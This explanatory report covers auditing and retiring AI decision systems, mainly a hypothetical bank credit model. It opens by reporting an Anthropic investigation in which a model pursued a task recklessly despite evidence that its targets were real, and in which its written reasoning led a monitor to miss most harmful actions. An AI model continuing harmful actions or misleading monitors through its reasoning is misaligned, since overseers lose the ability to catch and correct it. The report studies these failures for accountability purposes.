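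Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review, although the earliest dated from April. The logs had been there for months, but nobody had examined them thoroughly enough. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The review covered 141,006 test runs but missed some relevant transcripts. While gathering records for METR in August, staff discovered these transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. An investigator therefore needs both the logs and a complete list of them to claim that something happened only three times.

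Anthropic used these records in its September assessment to establish which model had acted, what its instructions were, and what it did in which order. It found no sign that the models had coordinated or concealed their actions. In the fourth incident, the model tried to abandon an impossible task, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it tried to give up seven more times.

The transcripts were not enough to establish what the models believed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it revised this conclusion and regretted making "such strong claims" based on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

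The revision came largely from experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. They also restarted the model at an important moment and added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the harmful path about as often. It mostly stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

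Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task and that its conduct was reckless. The researchers couldn't have supported this conclusion with a log alone, because they also needed the same version of the model and enough of the original transcript to restart the model from a chosen point.

The written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of the actions when it read the transcript without the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when the reasoning was included. A bank that uses one language model to check another's work should therefore let the checker examine the actions separately from the explanation.

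In another experiment, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. This is a reason to require human approval just before the bank's agent sends a letter, instead of relying on an instruction at the start of the case.

Anthropic was investigating itself, and it used language models to classify much of the evidence without checking every classification by hand. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with broad access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough outside investigation also requires being able to run the models and search their training data.

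Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made the model worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake.

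To study the effect, researchers went back to a copy of the model from midway through training and compared the released model with a version that had received more of this practice. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the alternative about 2.8. If Anthropic had deleted the intermediate copy when it released Mythos 5, it couldn't have made this comparison from the same starting point.

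## What must remain available after a system is retired?

Anthropic could study its test incidents in detail because it still had the transcripts, the model and an earlier copy of the model. A bank that replaces its credit model may keep none of these, even though complaints about the old model's decisions can arrive years later. The refused applicant might apply for a mortgage three years after the refusal and only then discover the other woman's missed payments.

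Courts and inquiries can take much longer, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted branch managers using evidence from Horizon, an ordinary accounting program that reported false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions in April 2021, some of which dated from the early 2000s.

A model can also keep affecting people after it is retired, and *AI Debris* (2026) calls these lasting effects "AI debris". For example, the bank might train its next model on borrowers the old one approved, so the people it wrongly refused would be missing from the new data. The paper proposes a decommissioning protocol that would make a retired system easier to trace and its decisions easier to contest, but researchers still have to validate the indicators for measuring these effects.

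### Why organisations abandon systems

Some retirements are planned, but many follow a failure. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) studied cancelled government systems. Carnegie UK (2022), which published the study with the Data Justice Lab, reports 61 of them across Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. The researchers described early results in The MJ, a British local government magazine, where they reported that the reasons for cancellation varied and often overlapped, and that some agencies had found a system less useful than they expected.

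*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the rest. The campaigns tended to go through six phases, which could repeat: people discovered the system, gathered evidence about it, publicised the problem and argued with the owner, who then made a decision and sometimes shut the system down.

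In Arkansas, an algorithm called RUGS cut people's home care hours under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One recipient asked the state to turn it off, and nobody at the state could explain why her hours had fallen. The state abandoned RUGS three years later, after a court invalidated it. But someone who went without enough care in those years would still need the old calculation to show how many hours she had lost.

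Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so 24 out of 40 isn't a general success rate. They also suspect that organisations had unpublished reasons, such as pressure from shareholders. An organisation might abandon a system to avoid explaining it.

Planned reviews make a system's retirement less dependent on someone campaigning for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies adopt a sunset clause when they introduce a system that makes decisions about people. The clause would require them to evaluate the system after, say, three years, and consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing or the risks too great. An agency that knows the review date can also decide early what to archive.

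### Retiring the credit model step by step

Some government guidance covers retirement explicitly. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), the Alan Turing Institute's proposal to the Council of Europe, ends its lifecycle with "model updating or de-provisioning". The Australian Government's *Decommission* standard covers the whole production system, including components that an agency repurposes, and distinguishes this from retiring a single model or dataset. New Jersey has guidelines on how long its agencies should keep public records from AI systems and how to dispose of them.

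NIST warns that indiscriminate deletion can increase an organisation's risk, because regulators, courts or security investigators may need the system later. Its guidance lists topics for a policy, without a fixed procedure. For the credit model, the bank could proceed like this:

1. **Trigger.** Someone with the authority to retire the model records the decision and the reason, such as a failed default check or a better replacement.
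2. **Notice.** The bank informs the vendor, its own complaints staff and every department that uses the scores. The mortgage department may depend on them without the model's owner knowing.
3. **Replacement.** For a month, the bank runs both models on the same applications and keeps the results, which show who would have got a different decision.
4. **Archiving.** It stores the model, the code that prepares the data, the settings, the logs and the documentation. Someone then reruns decision D-48213 from the archive and checks that the score is still 580.
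5. **Deletion.** It deletes surplus copies, closes accounts and records what it deleted, on whose authority.
6. **Remaining duties.** It names a person or department to answer questions about the old model, with a budget and a date for reviewing the archive.

The rerun in step 4 is worthwhile because an archive can look complete but lack software that the model needs. NIST suggests preserving whatever people would need to understand or run the old system, including its predictions, explanations, usernames and passwords. Nobody can open an encrypted archive if the only employee who knew the password has left. NIST also suggests that organisations keep retired models in the same inventory as active ones for a set period, so an investigator would have one place to look.

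### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

*Article 18* of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to keep certain documents available to the authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market or enters service. These include the technical documentation, the quality management system documentation and the declaration of conformity. If the vendor first sells the model in January 2028 and the bank retires it in January 2040, the duty ends in January 2038, two years before retirement.

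The bank must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The same minimum applies to logs under the vendor's control, according to *Article 19* as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The duty to log throughout the system's lifetime, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, doesn't extend these retention periods.

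If both companies keep only the minimum, the records disappear in this order:

| Date | Event | What the AI Act still requires them to keep |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | The model reaches the market | Documentation, and logs once use begins |
| March 2030 | The bank refuses the applicant | Documentation and the log of her refusal |
| September 2030 | Six months have passed since the refusal | Documentation and more recent logs |
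| January 2038 | The ten years end | Logs from the last six months |
| January 2040 | The bank retires the model | Logs from the last six months |
| July 2040 | Six months have passed since retirement | Nothing |

If the applicant complains in 2033, an authority can still read how the vendor designed the model, but the record of her refusal may be gone. Article 18 doesn't list the model or its training data either, so the vendor could keep every required document and still be unable to reproduce any score.

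Banks may have to keep logs for longer than the table suggests. Six months would be hard to defend as "appropriate" for a decision about a 25-year mortgage. As datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, explains, financial institutions must also keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Those records may have to be kept for more than six months. Employers that use hiring tools have no such rule. A substantially modified version of the model would probably count as a new system with its own ten-year period, but that wouldn't extend the period for the original version's documents.

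The vendor may also go bankrupt before the ten years are over. Under Article 18, each member state decides how the documents remain available in that case, so the applicant's chances may depend on where the vendor had its office.

The European Union's 2026 amendments didn't change these periods. They allow the Commission to limit several duties, including those in Articles 18 and 19, for AI in some regulated products if product law provides equivalent or better protection. This doesn't affect credit scoring.

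Keeping logs for a long time is of little use if nobody can find them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Evidence and the right to erasure

The Act's minimum retention period for logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under the GDPR, the bank may keep personal data only as long as it needs it for a legitimate purpose, and people can often ask the bank to erase it. A log that lets an investigator rerun a decision contains someone's income, debts and missed payments. Ten years of such logs would be a valuable target for thieves, and most of the people in them will never make a complaint that the logs could help investigate.

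Under the GDPR, the bank can refuse to erase data that it needs to fulfil a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. The applicant can also demand that the bank keep data she needs for her own claim, even if the bank no longer needs it, and stop using it for anything else. But she has to ask before the bank deletes the log, and she may not yet know that anything went wrong.

The bank therefore needs a default that protects people who haven't complained. It could move old logs to a restricted archive that loan officers and marketing staff can't open, record every access, and delete each entry when the time limit for claims has passed. This preserves the most evidence, but people have to trust the bank to respect the restrictions.

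Alternatively, the bank could send the applicant a digitally signed copy of her log entry with the refusal letter. It could then delete its own copy much sooner, because it couldn't credibly dispute a copy it had signed. If it had also preserved the model's weights, an expert could rerun her case years later. This arrangement wouldn't help an applicant who lost the letter, or a regulator who wanted to compare thousands of refusals.

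To allow comparisons between groups, the bank could keep approval and default counts by score band, which usually reveal little about any individual. It could also keep a sealed test set, a fixed collection of invented applications that the vendor can't see or train on. A regulator could use the old model's scores for these applications to check whether the replacement treats career breaks differently. But the test set can't replace the logs, because it can't include faults that nobody anticipated, such as two merged payment records. A restricted archive with a firm deletion date seems the best default for credit decisions, with the signed copy to protect against the bank losing or altering its records.

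### When a hosted model disappears

A company can archive a credit model only if it has a copy. Many language models run only on the developer's computers, and the developer decides when to withdraw them.

Suppose a loan officer used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2026 to draft a memo that recommended refusing a loan to an applicant with four missed payments. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page records that the company announced the model's retirement on 30 September and withdrew it on 30 November. If the bank logged the memo, it can still show what the model wrote. But nobody can rerun the model without the missed payments in the file to test whether they were decisive. If the memo was faulty, the bank also can't rerun 500 other files to check for the same fault.

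Even while a model is available, rerunning it may give a different answer, because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature used to let customers reduce this variation, but Anthropic removed it from the latest version of its programming interface in October 2026. An investigator now has to run the same file many times and report how often the model recommends refusal.

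OpenAI also publishes its retirement policy. In late 2026 the two companies' terms were as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 60 days for publicly released models | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews |
| After retirement | Requests fail | The standard interface accepts no requests |
| Continued access | Claude Opus 3 only, with no promise for other models | Dedicated capacity in some cases, by arrangement |
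| Preservation of weights | For at least the company's lifetime | No commitment in the retirement policy |

OpenAI's policy has an exception for safety and compliance concerns. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. The retirement page has no explanation, and a developer complained on OpenAI's forum about a shutdown "without required notice". Versions that customers have trained further on their own data shut down with the model they are based on, so a bank could lose its adapted model too.

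In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models and of future models with significant internal use. Its stated reasons include safety, research and the possible welfare of the models. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in the blog post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories. Anthropic also records an interview with each model before retirement. It acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that context can bias the answers, so an interview would be poor evidence of how the model had handled, for example, a loan file.

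Preserved weights keep an investigation possible, but the commitment gives customers and complainants no right to have anyone run them. An exact rerun would also require the original instructions, filters and tools. The bank can reduce its dependence on the developer by running a fixed set of test files through the model during the notice period and saving every answer.

Silently replacing a retired model is worse for an investigator than returning an error message. According to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirement dates, Google planned to automatically redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December 2026. If a bank logs only the name of the model it requested, its December entries will show a model that didn't write the memos.

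### Withdrawn datasets and deletion orders

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove copies already downloaded. In 2019 Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a collection of surveillance video from its campus, and Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, which contained about ten million photos of faces. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan later examined nearly a thousand papers that cited either dataset or another collection of face photos. They found that researchers had continued to use both withdrawn datasets, sometimes in altered versions under other names.

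A dataset's owner can make this less likely by leaving a notice at the old address that gives the reason for the withdrawal and the hashes of the files. A vendor could search its own records for those hashes. Altered copies would have different hashes, so the vendor would also need to know which datasets its suppliers had started from.

Regulators can order a company to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo app had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from children. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection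 authorities, said in December 2024 that an authority can order the erasure of an unlawfully developed model if this is proportionate.

These orders prevent a company from keeping the benefit of data after deleting it. They depend on earlier record-keeping, because a company that can't trace a dataset to the models trained on it doesn't know what to delete, and the regulator can't easily check whether it has complied.

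Deletion can also destroy evidence that other people need. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters or troublemakers. The FTC also ordered the company to delete the images and any models developed from them. After that, a customer wrongly accused by staff could no longer have an expert test how the system handled faces like hers.

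FTC orders of this kind usually let a company keep material that the law or a pending lawsuit requires. This protects people who have already sued, but not someone who learns a year later why the guards followed her. A court or regulator could hold a sealed copy for a few years, for testing only, so the company couldn't profit from it. But the copy would preserve the faces of people who never agreed to be in the database, and some of them would rather have it destroyed.

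## How can trust be assessed at each stage?

Even if the bank has a complete archive, can rerun any old decision and has passed an independent audit, people still have to decide how far to trust the model. Loan officers decide whether to act on a score, the board decides whether to renew the vendor's contract, and applicants decide whether to complain. Few of them will read the records. Most will rely on a general impression of the model's trustworthiness, which may have little to do with how good the model is.

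### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish four concepts that people often confuse when discussing trust in AI. Trustworthiness is a system's actual capacity to do what people rely on it to do. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's opinion of that capacity. Trust is the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to the system because of that opinion. Reliance is acting on the system's output, such as refusing a loan because the system gave the applicant a low score.

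The model's trustworthiness, the loan officers' trust in it, and their reliance on it can each change without the others. If the data seller corrects its matching rule, the model becomes more trustworthy, but the officers may not notice. An officer may think highly of the model and still check every large loan by hand, because a mistake would be expensive. Another may distrust the model and follow it anyway, because she has only two minutes per case.

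People's opinions of a system can change without much change in their behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information made people's confidence in the system match its reliability more closely, but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice.

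By then researchers had also stopped assuming that more trust was better. Studies in the 1980s had found that people often followed computer advice even when it was clearly wrong, and operators had contributed to accidents by ignoring reliable information from their control systems. The goal became "appropriate" trust, roughly trust that matches what the system can do, though Mehrotra and colleagues found no single accepted definition.

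### When is trust warranted?

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trust more precisely in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that "I trust the model" is incomplete without an explicit "contract", the particular thing the person expects the model to do. An officer might trust the credit model to be equally accurate for men and women, but not to assess recent immigrants accurately. They also hold that trust requires risk. The officer risks approving someone who will default, and the applicant risks being denied a loan she deserves. If participants in an experiment have nothing to lose, asking them whether they trust a model doesn't measure trust.

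Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both a good model and a good interface, so the two often go together, but the interface doesn't improve the predictions. An officer who trusts the model because of its polished interface would still trust it if the vendor secretly replaced it with a worse one. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the current model is excellent.

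The definition suggests a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change what the system can do, for example by making its predictions worse, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Measure their trust again. The more it changes, the more of it was warranted.

The bank could give its officers 200 old applications whose outcomes it knows, with scores from the normal model, and then 200 more with scores from a deliberately weakened version. The screens would look identical. If the officers trusted and followed the scores just as much both times, something other than the model's performance was probably causing their trust. The bank should use old cases because a weakened model would harm current applicants.

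A negative result is hard to interpret, though. Officers who never learn which borrowers repaid can't tell that the scores have become worse, so their trust might stay the same in the experiment but fall after a year of bad loans. The definition requires only that a change in the model's capability could *in theory* change their trust. Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of evaluation underdeveloped and cite an experiment in which even data scientists, who partly understood the mathematics, developed unwarranted trust in models.

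People's trust in a model can be warranted even if they don't understand it. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a model reasons sensibly, from extrinsic trust, which comes from how it performs in tests or in use. Extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, so the applicant could reasonably trust the model because an auditor approved it, if a bad model would have failed the audit. Auditors missed many of the faults planted in the experiments, so this condition may not hold even when a model has been certified.

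### The cues people go by

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to judging someone's personality. We might conclude that a person is extraverted because she is talkative and wears colourful clothes, and we might be wrong. Its Trustworthiness Assessment Model applies psychological theories about such judgements to AI. People look for cues, such as an accuracy figure or a company's logo, and use them to form an opinion.

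According to the model, the accuracy of the opinion depends on four conditions. On the system's side, the cue has to be relevant and available. On the person's side, she has to detect it and use it correctly. The other woman's missed payments in the applicant's file show how each condition can fail:

| Condition | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The officer goes by the polished screen, which has nothing to do with whether the file is right |
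| Availability | The data seller knows that its matching fails for common surnames but tells nobody |
| Detection | The vendor mentions the problem on page 140 of its documentation, which the officer never opens |
| Use | The screen shows "match 61%", and the officer takes this for the chance of repayment |

The remedies differ too. Training officers to read the screen more carefully would help only with the last two failures. This training would not help if the data seller kept its error rate secret.

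An assessment can also be justified without being accurate. If the officer weighed every available cue sensibly and none suggested that the file contained someone else's payments, her confidence in the score was reasonable even though the score was wrong. Schlicker and colleagues warn against accusing such a person of badly calibrated trust when the fault is a missing cue. The bank's weakened-model experiment can't distinguish badly calibrated trust from a missing cue, so the bank would also need to ask what the officers could see.

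In this model, even a system's actual trustworthiness depends on who is judging it. A novice might accept a diagnostic tool that is right 85% of the time, because he would do worse alone, while an expert might want 95%. The same tool can also be more accurate for one person than for another with the same standard. In Schlicker and colleagues' example, a tool recognises skin cancer with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so a patient who wants at least 90% should trust it if her skin is light but not if it is dark.

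### How one assessment becomes another's evidence

Most people judge a system partly by what others think of it. Schlicker and colleagues call information straight from the system a primary cue, and information from somebody's earlier assessment a secondary cue. A developer's accuracy report is a secondary cue for a certifier, the certifier's label is one for a company considering buying the system, and a manager's praise is one for the staff who have to use it.

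In the credit chain, information could get lost at every step. The seller tells the vendor that it matched 99% of payment records to a person, but not how many it matched to the wrong person. The vendor describes its data as "high quality" in the documentation. The auditor, who was asked only about approval rates for men and women, reports that the model passed. The bank's managers tell the loan officers that the model is "independently certified". None of these statements is a lie, but by the end an officer may believe that an expert has checked the applicant's file.

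This happens partly because each party has its own standard. The vendor wants scores that are accurate on average, the auditor checks a ratio, and the bank wants fewer defaults. The applicant wants her file to contain only her own payments, and none of the others tested for that. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that assessments might be more accurate if everyone who passes one on stated the standard behind it. They also propose expiry dates for cues such as performance figures, which can become irrelevant when circumstances change.

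The model is a theory, and its predictions still need testing. Some evidence supports the idea that other people's involvement matters. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues held 51 interviews with 65 people about a virtual doctor based on a language model. Some participants didn't trust it at all, some trusted it completely, and many trusted it conditionally. Whether third parties had been involved in developing and testing the system was crucial to their assessments. In Vienna, residents who tried a carbon footprint calculator cared less about how its calculation worked than about who had made it. They trusted it largely because it came from researchers rather than a profit-seeking company.

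Interviews can show which cues people rely on, but not whether those cues led them to judge accurately. The Viennese residents' rule was easy to apply and fairly sensible, since a researcher may have less reason to deceive them, but it wouldn't protect them from an honest mistake in the formula.

### The chain of trust

Technical faults pass from one stage of machine learning to the next. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "chain of trust" for the way decisions at one stage affect trust at others. The stages are data collection, data preparation, feature extraction (turning raw data into the factors a model uses), training, testing and inference (producing outputs for new cases). A company may repeat the whole chain whenever it retrains the model.

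A change in the system may not affect trust until much later. If the vendor removes a source of bias while preparing its data, the model becomes fairer, but users have no reason to trust it more until they see better results or read about them. Trust can also fall without any change in the system, for example after news that a similar service has lost its customers' data. A survey of trust taken during one stage is therefore poor evidence about the work done in that stage. In March the officers' opinion of the model may mostly reflect data that the vendor prepared two years earlier, or something they read about another bank.

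Toreini and colleagues sort the technologies that could support trust into four classes:

- Fairness technologies detect or prevent discrimination. They can adjust the training data, the training itself or the finished model's outputs.
- Explainability technologies give people an understandable account of an output.
- Auditability technologies let outsiders monitor or challenge a system, for example by tracing where its data came from.
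- Safety technologies keep the system working as intended when somebody attacks it, for instance by planting false records in the training data. Many people would call this security.

All four supplement accuracy and would be of little use without it. They can also conflict with each other, since a detailed trail of personal data would help a thief as well as an auditor.

The classification is useful for finding gaps, since a vendor might have excellent explanations but no defence against false records. But it rests on the researchers' own reading of the technologies and several dozen policy documents, and they didn't measure whether any of the four classes increases trust, let alone warranted trust. Accountability isn't one of the classes, which seems right because software can't be held accountable for anyone's conduct.

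### Do explanations increase trust?

Explainability is the only one of the four with a large body of research on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched for work published between 2017 and 2024 and narrowed 1,305 results to 90 studies. They calculated an average correlation between explainability and trust of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so explainability accounted statistically for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

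The narrow interval describes the average, and the results of individual studies varied much more. About 78% of the variation between studies was not due to chance. The variance that Atf and Lewis report suggests that the true correlation in a particular setting would usually lie between zero and nearly 0.4. A bank that adds explanations to its credit scores could therefore see a noticeable increase in trust or none.

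The paper gives the average as 0.194 in places and calls it both weak and moderate, although it is weak on the paper's own scale. Sixty of the studies used surveys, and most of the systems were not generative AI. The search required the words "explainability" and "trust", so it could easily have missed experiments that measured reliance. A correlation also doesn't show that explanations caused the trust.

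The main limitation is that even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the trust was warranted. As the experiments on faithfulness showed, an explanation can be convincing and wrong. If explanations raised trust in good and bad models equally, the average would look just as encouraging.

### Trust and the use of evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that looked at what people did, as well as what they felt, when they checked facts with the help of an AI system. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight factual claims. For each claim, the system showed a verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents that participants could open. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third got neither. Participants could either use the verdict or decide that the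 claim needed more research.

Participants used the verdict in 73% of the cases in which it was right and 36% of those in which it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. The explanations had no detectable effect on this ability, but they did reduce how much people read. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Many participants apparently treated the explanation as a summary and didn't open all the documents.

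Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system. Those with higher scores had followed its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.425) and were less likely to have based their decisions on the documents (−0.29). The second relationship is fairly weak, and it is unclear which caused which. Some people checked because they were suspicious (one wrote "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed"), while others may have become suspicious after finding mistakes.

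The questionnaire may not have measured trust. A later version of the study, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports the same correlations but calls the measure "subjective reliance".

A bank should be careful if its officers say in a survey that they highly trust the credit model. The officers who trust it most might be the ones who never open the payment records, where the applicant's old address could have shown that something was wrong. The managers who commissioned the survey would still see the result as good news.

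### Measuring reliance

To find out whether officers rely on the model sensibly, the bank has to compare their decisions before and after they see the score. The bank can tell whether the model influenced an officer only when the two initially disagree, because if both expect a borrower to repay, she could have reached the same decision without the model.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures for this in 2023, which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person gives up her own wrong answer for correct advice:

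$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases in which she switches to the correct advice}}{\text{cases in which she was wrong and the advice was correct}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her own correct answer against bad advice:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases in which she keeps her correct answer}}{\text{cases in which she was right and the advice was wrong}}$$

Suppose the bank gives its officers old applications and asks them to predict whether each borrower repaid. They answer, see the model's prediction and answer again. They disagree with the model in 60 cases, and the model is right in 40 of them. The bank then adds explanations to the predictions and repeats the exercise with 60 similar disagreements:

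| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice (of 40) | 30 | 36 |
| Kept own correct answer against bad advice (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 30% |
| Advice accepted, good or bad (of 60) | 38 | 50 |
| Correct final answers (of 60) | 42 | 42 |

With explanations, the officers accepted the model's advice 50 times instead of 38, and in a survey they would probably say that they trusted it more. But they got the same number of cases right as before, because they accepted six more good predictions and also six more bad ones (14 instead of 8).

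Their ability to tell good advice from bad got worse with explanations. Without explanations, they accepted 75% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, a difference of 35 percentage points. With explanations, they accepted 90% and 70%, a difference of 20 points. The explanations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

The total number of correct answers stayed the same only because the model was right in two thirds of the disagreements. If it had been right in 54 of the 60, the same behaviour would have raised the total from about 44 to about 50. If it had been right in only 30, the total would have fallen from about 40 to 36. A vendor could therefore make its explanations look helpful by testing them with an unusually accurate model. The bank should ask for both measures, not just the total.

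With so few cases, chance could also explain some of the change, so a real test would need several hundred disagreements. The bank would have to decide how serious each kind of mistake is, because wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly granting one harm different people. It can calculate the measures only for people whose repayments it knows, which leaves out everyone it refused.

### What experiments have found

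Real experiments have produced similar patterns. According to Casolin and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations based on the important factors made people more likely to accept correct advice, but no better at resisting bad advice. In a study with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues compared such explanations with examples of similar cases. Neither kind improved any form of reliance compared with advice given without an explanation. Participants relied more on incorrect advice when it came with examples, although the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to understand.

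Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested another kind of transparency. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement didn't indicate accuracy. Participants who saw the sources agree still followed the advice more often, but seeing a conflict didn't change participants' decisions.

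Written explanations also made participants follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Participants' accuracy improved, but when an AI system is right three times out of four, people can become more accurate by following it more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose work Casolin and colleagues summarise, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the consequences of being wrong. In five studies, they found that easily understood explanations could reduce over-reliance, and that people used explanations more when accuracy paid better. On this view, the officer with two minutes per case accepts the score because checking it takes more effort than avoiding a mistake is worth to her. Another eight minutes might help her more than a better explanation.

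Raees and Papangelis (2026) also found mixed results in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Methods that made people think before accepting advice, such as requiring them to answer first, tended to help. Explanations based on factors or examples often had no effect. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as trust, and finds that the best support depends on the task.

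Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, and seven used simulated AI, so the results may not apply to experienced loan officers. Most also had participants answer before they saw the advice, which the measures require. Answering first can reduce over-reliance, so officers may be more careful in a test than at work.

### An assessment at every stage

Reliance measures apply only when people are using a system or trying it out. Earlier, others have to assess whether it deserves to be used. For the credit model, the assessments could look like this:

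| Stage | Who assesses | Evidence | Test | Fault that may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The bank's board | Purpose and alternatives | Can the board name a result that would make it reject the model? | The model answers the wrong question, which shows only in use |
| Data collection | The vendor's data team | The seller's matching rule and delivery records | Compare a sample with the lenders' own statements | Rare merged records, until an applicant complains |
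| Development | Internal auditors | Training runs, removed rows, rejected models | Retrain without doubtful records and compare scores | A postcode that stands in for ethnicity, until someone compares groups |
| Evaluation | An independent auditor | Results on cases the vendor didn't choose | Compare error rates by group; look for planted faults | Failures on applicants unlike those in the test |
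| Release | The vendor, then the bank as buyer | Technical documentation and instructions | Try the model on the bank's own past applicants | Officers who have too little time to question a score |
| Use | The bank and its regulator | Logs, overruled scores, repayments | Measure both kinds of reliance; check defaults | Good borrowers the bank refused, who never get to repay |
| Retirement | The bank's records staff | The archived model and logs | Rerun an old decision | Bias that the next model inherited from the old one's decisions |

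The assessors have different interests as well as different evidence. The vendor's data team would have to report its own employer's mistakes, and a loan officer who overrules the score too often may annoy her manager. For each row, the bank should therefore also record who could have objected and what they would have risked by objecting.

A good result at one stage can depend on a problem at another. Suppose the auditor tests the model on repayment data from the same seller. The test data then contain the same kind of merged records as the training data, and the model may do well because of this. The auditor's result is correct for those data, but it doesn't independently confirm that the data are sound.

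### Why stage scores shouldn't be averaged

Giving a busy board a single average score can hide a serious failure at one stage. Suppose a consultant rates each of the seven stages from 0 to 10. One vendor gets 8 for every stage, and another gets 9 for six stages and 2 for data collection. Both average 8, but the second vendor may be giving thousands of applicants scores based on other people's debts. Its excellent archive would help those applicants prove the error but wouldn't compensate them for it.

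Averaging is misleading even if the ratings are probabilities. Suppose each stage has a 95% chance of being free of serious faults. The average is 95%, but the chance that all seven are free of them is

$$0.95^7\approx70\%$$

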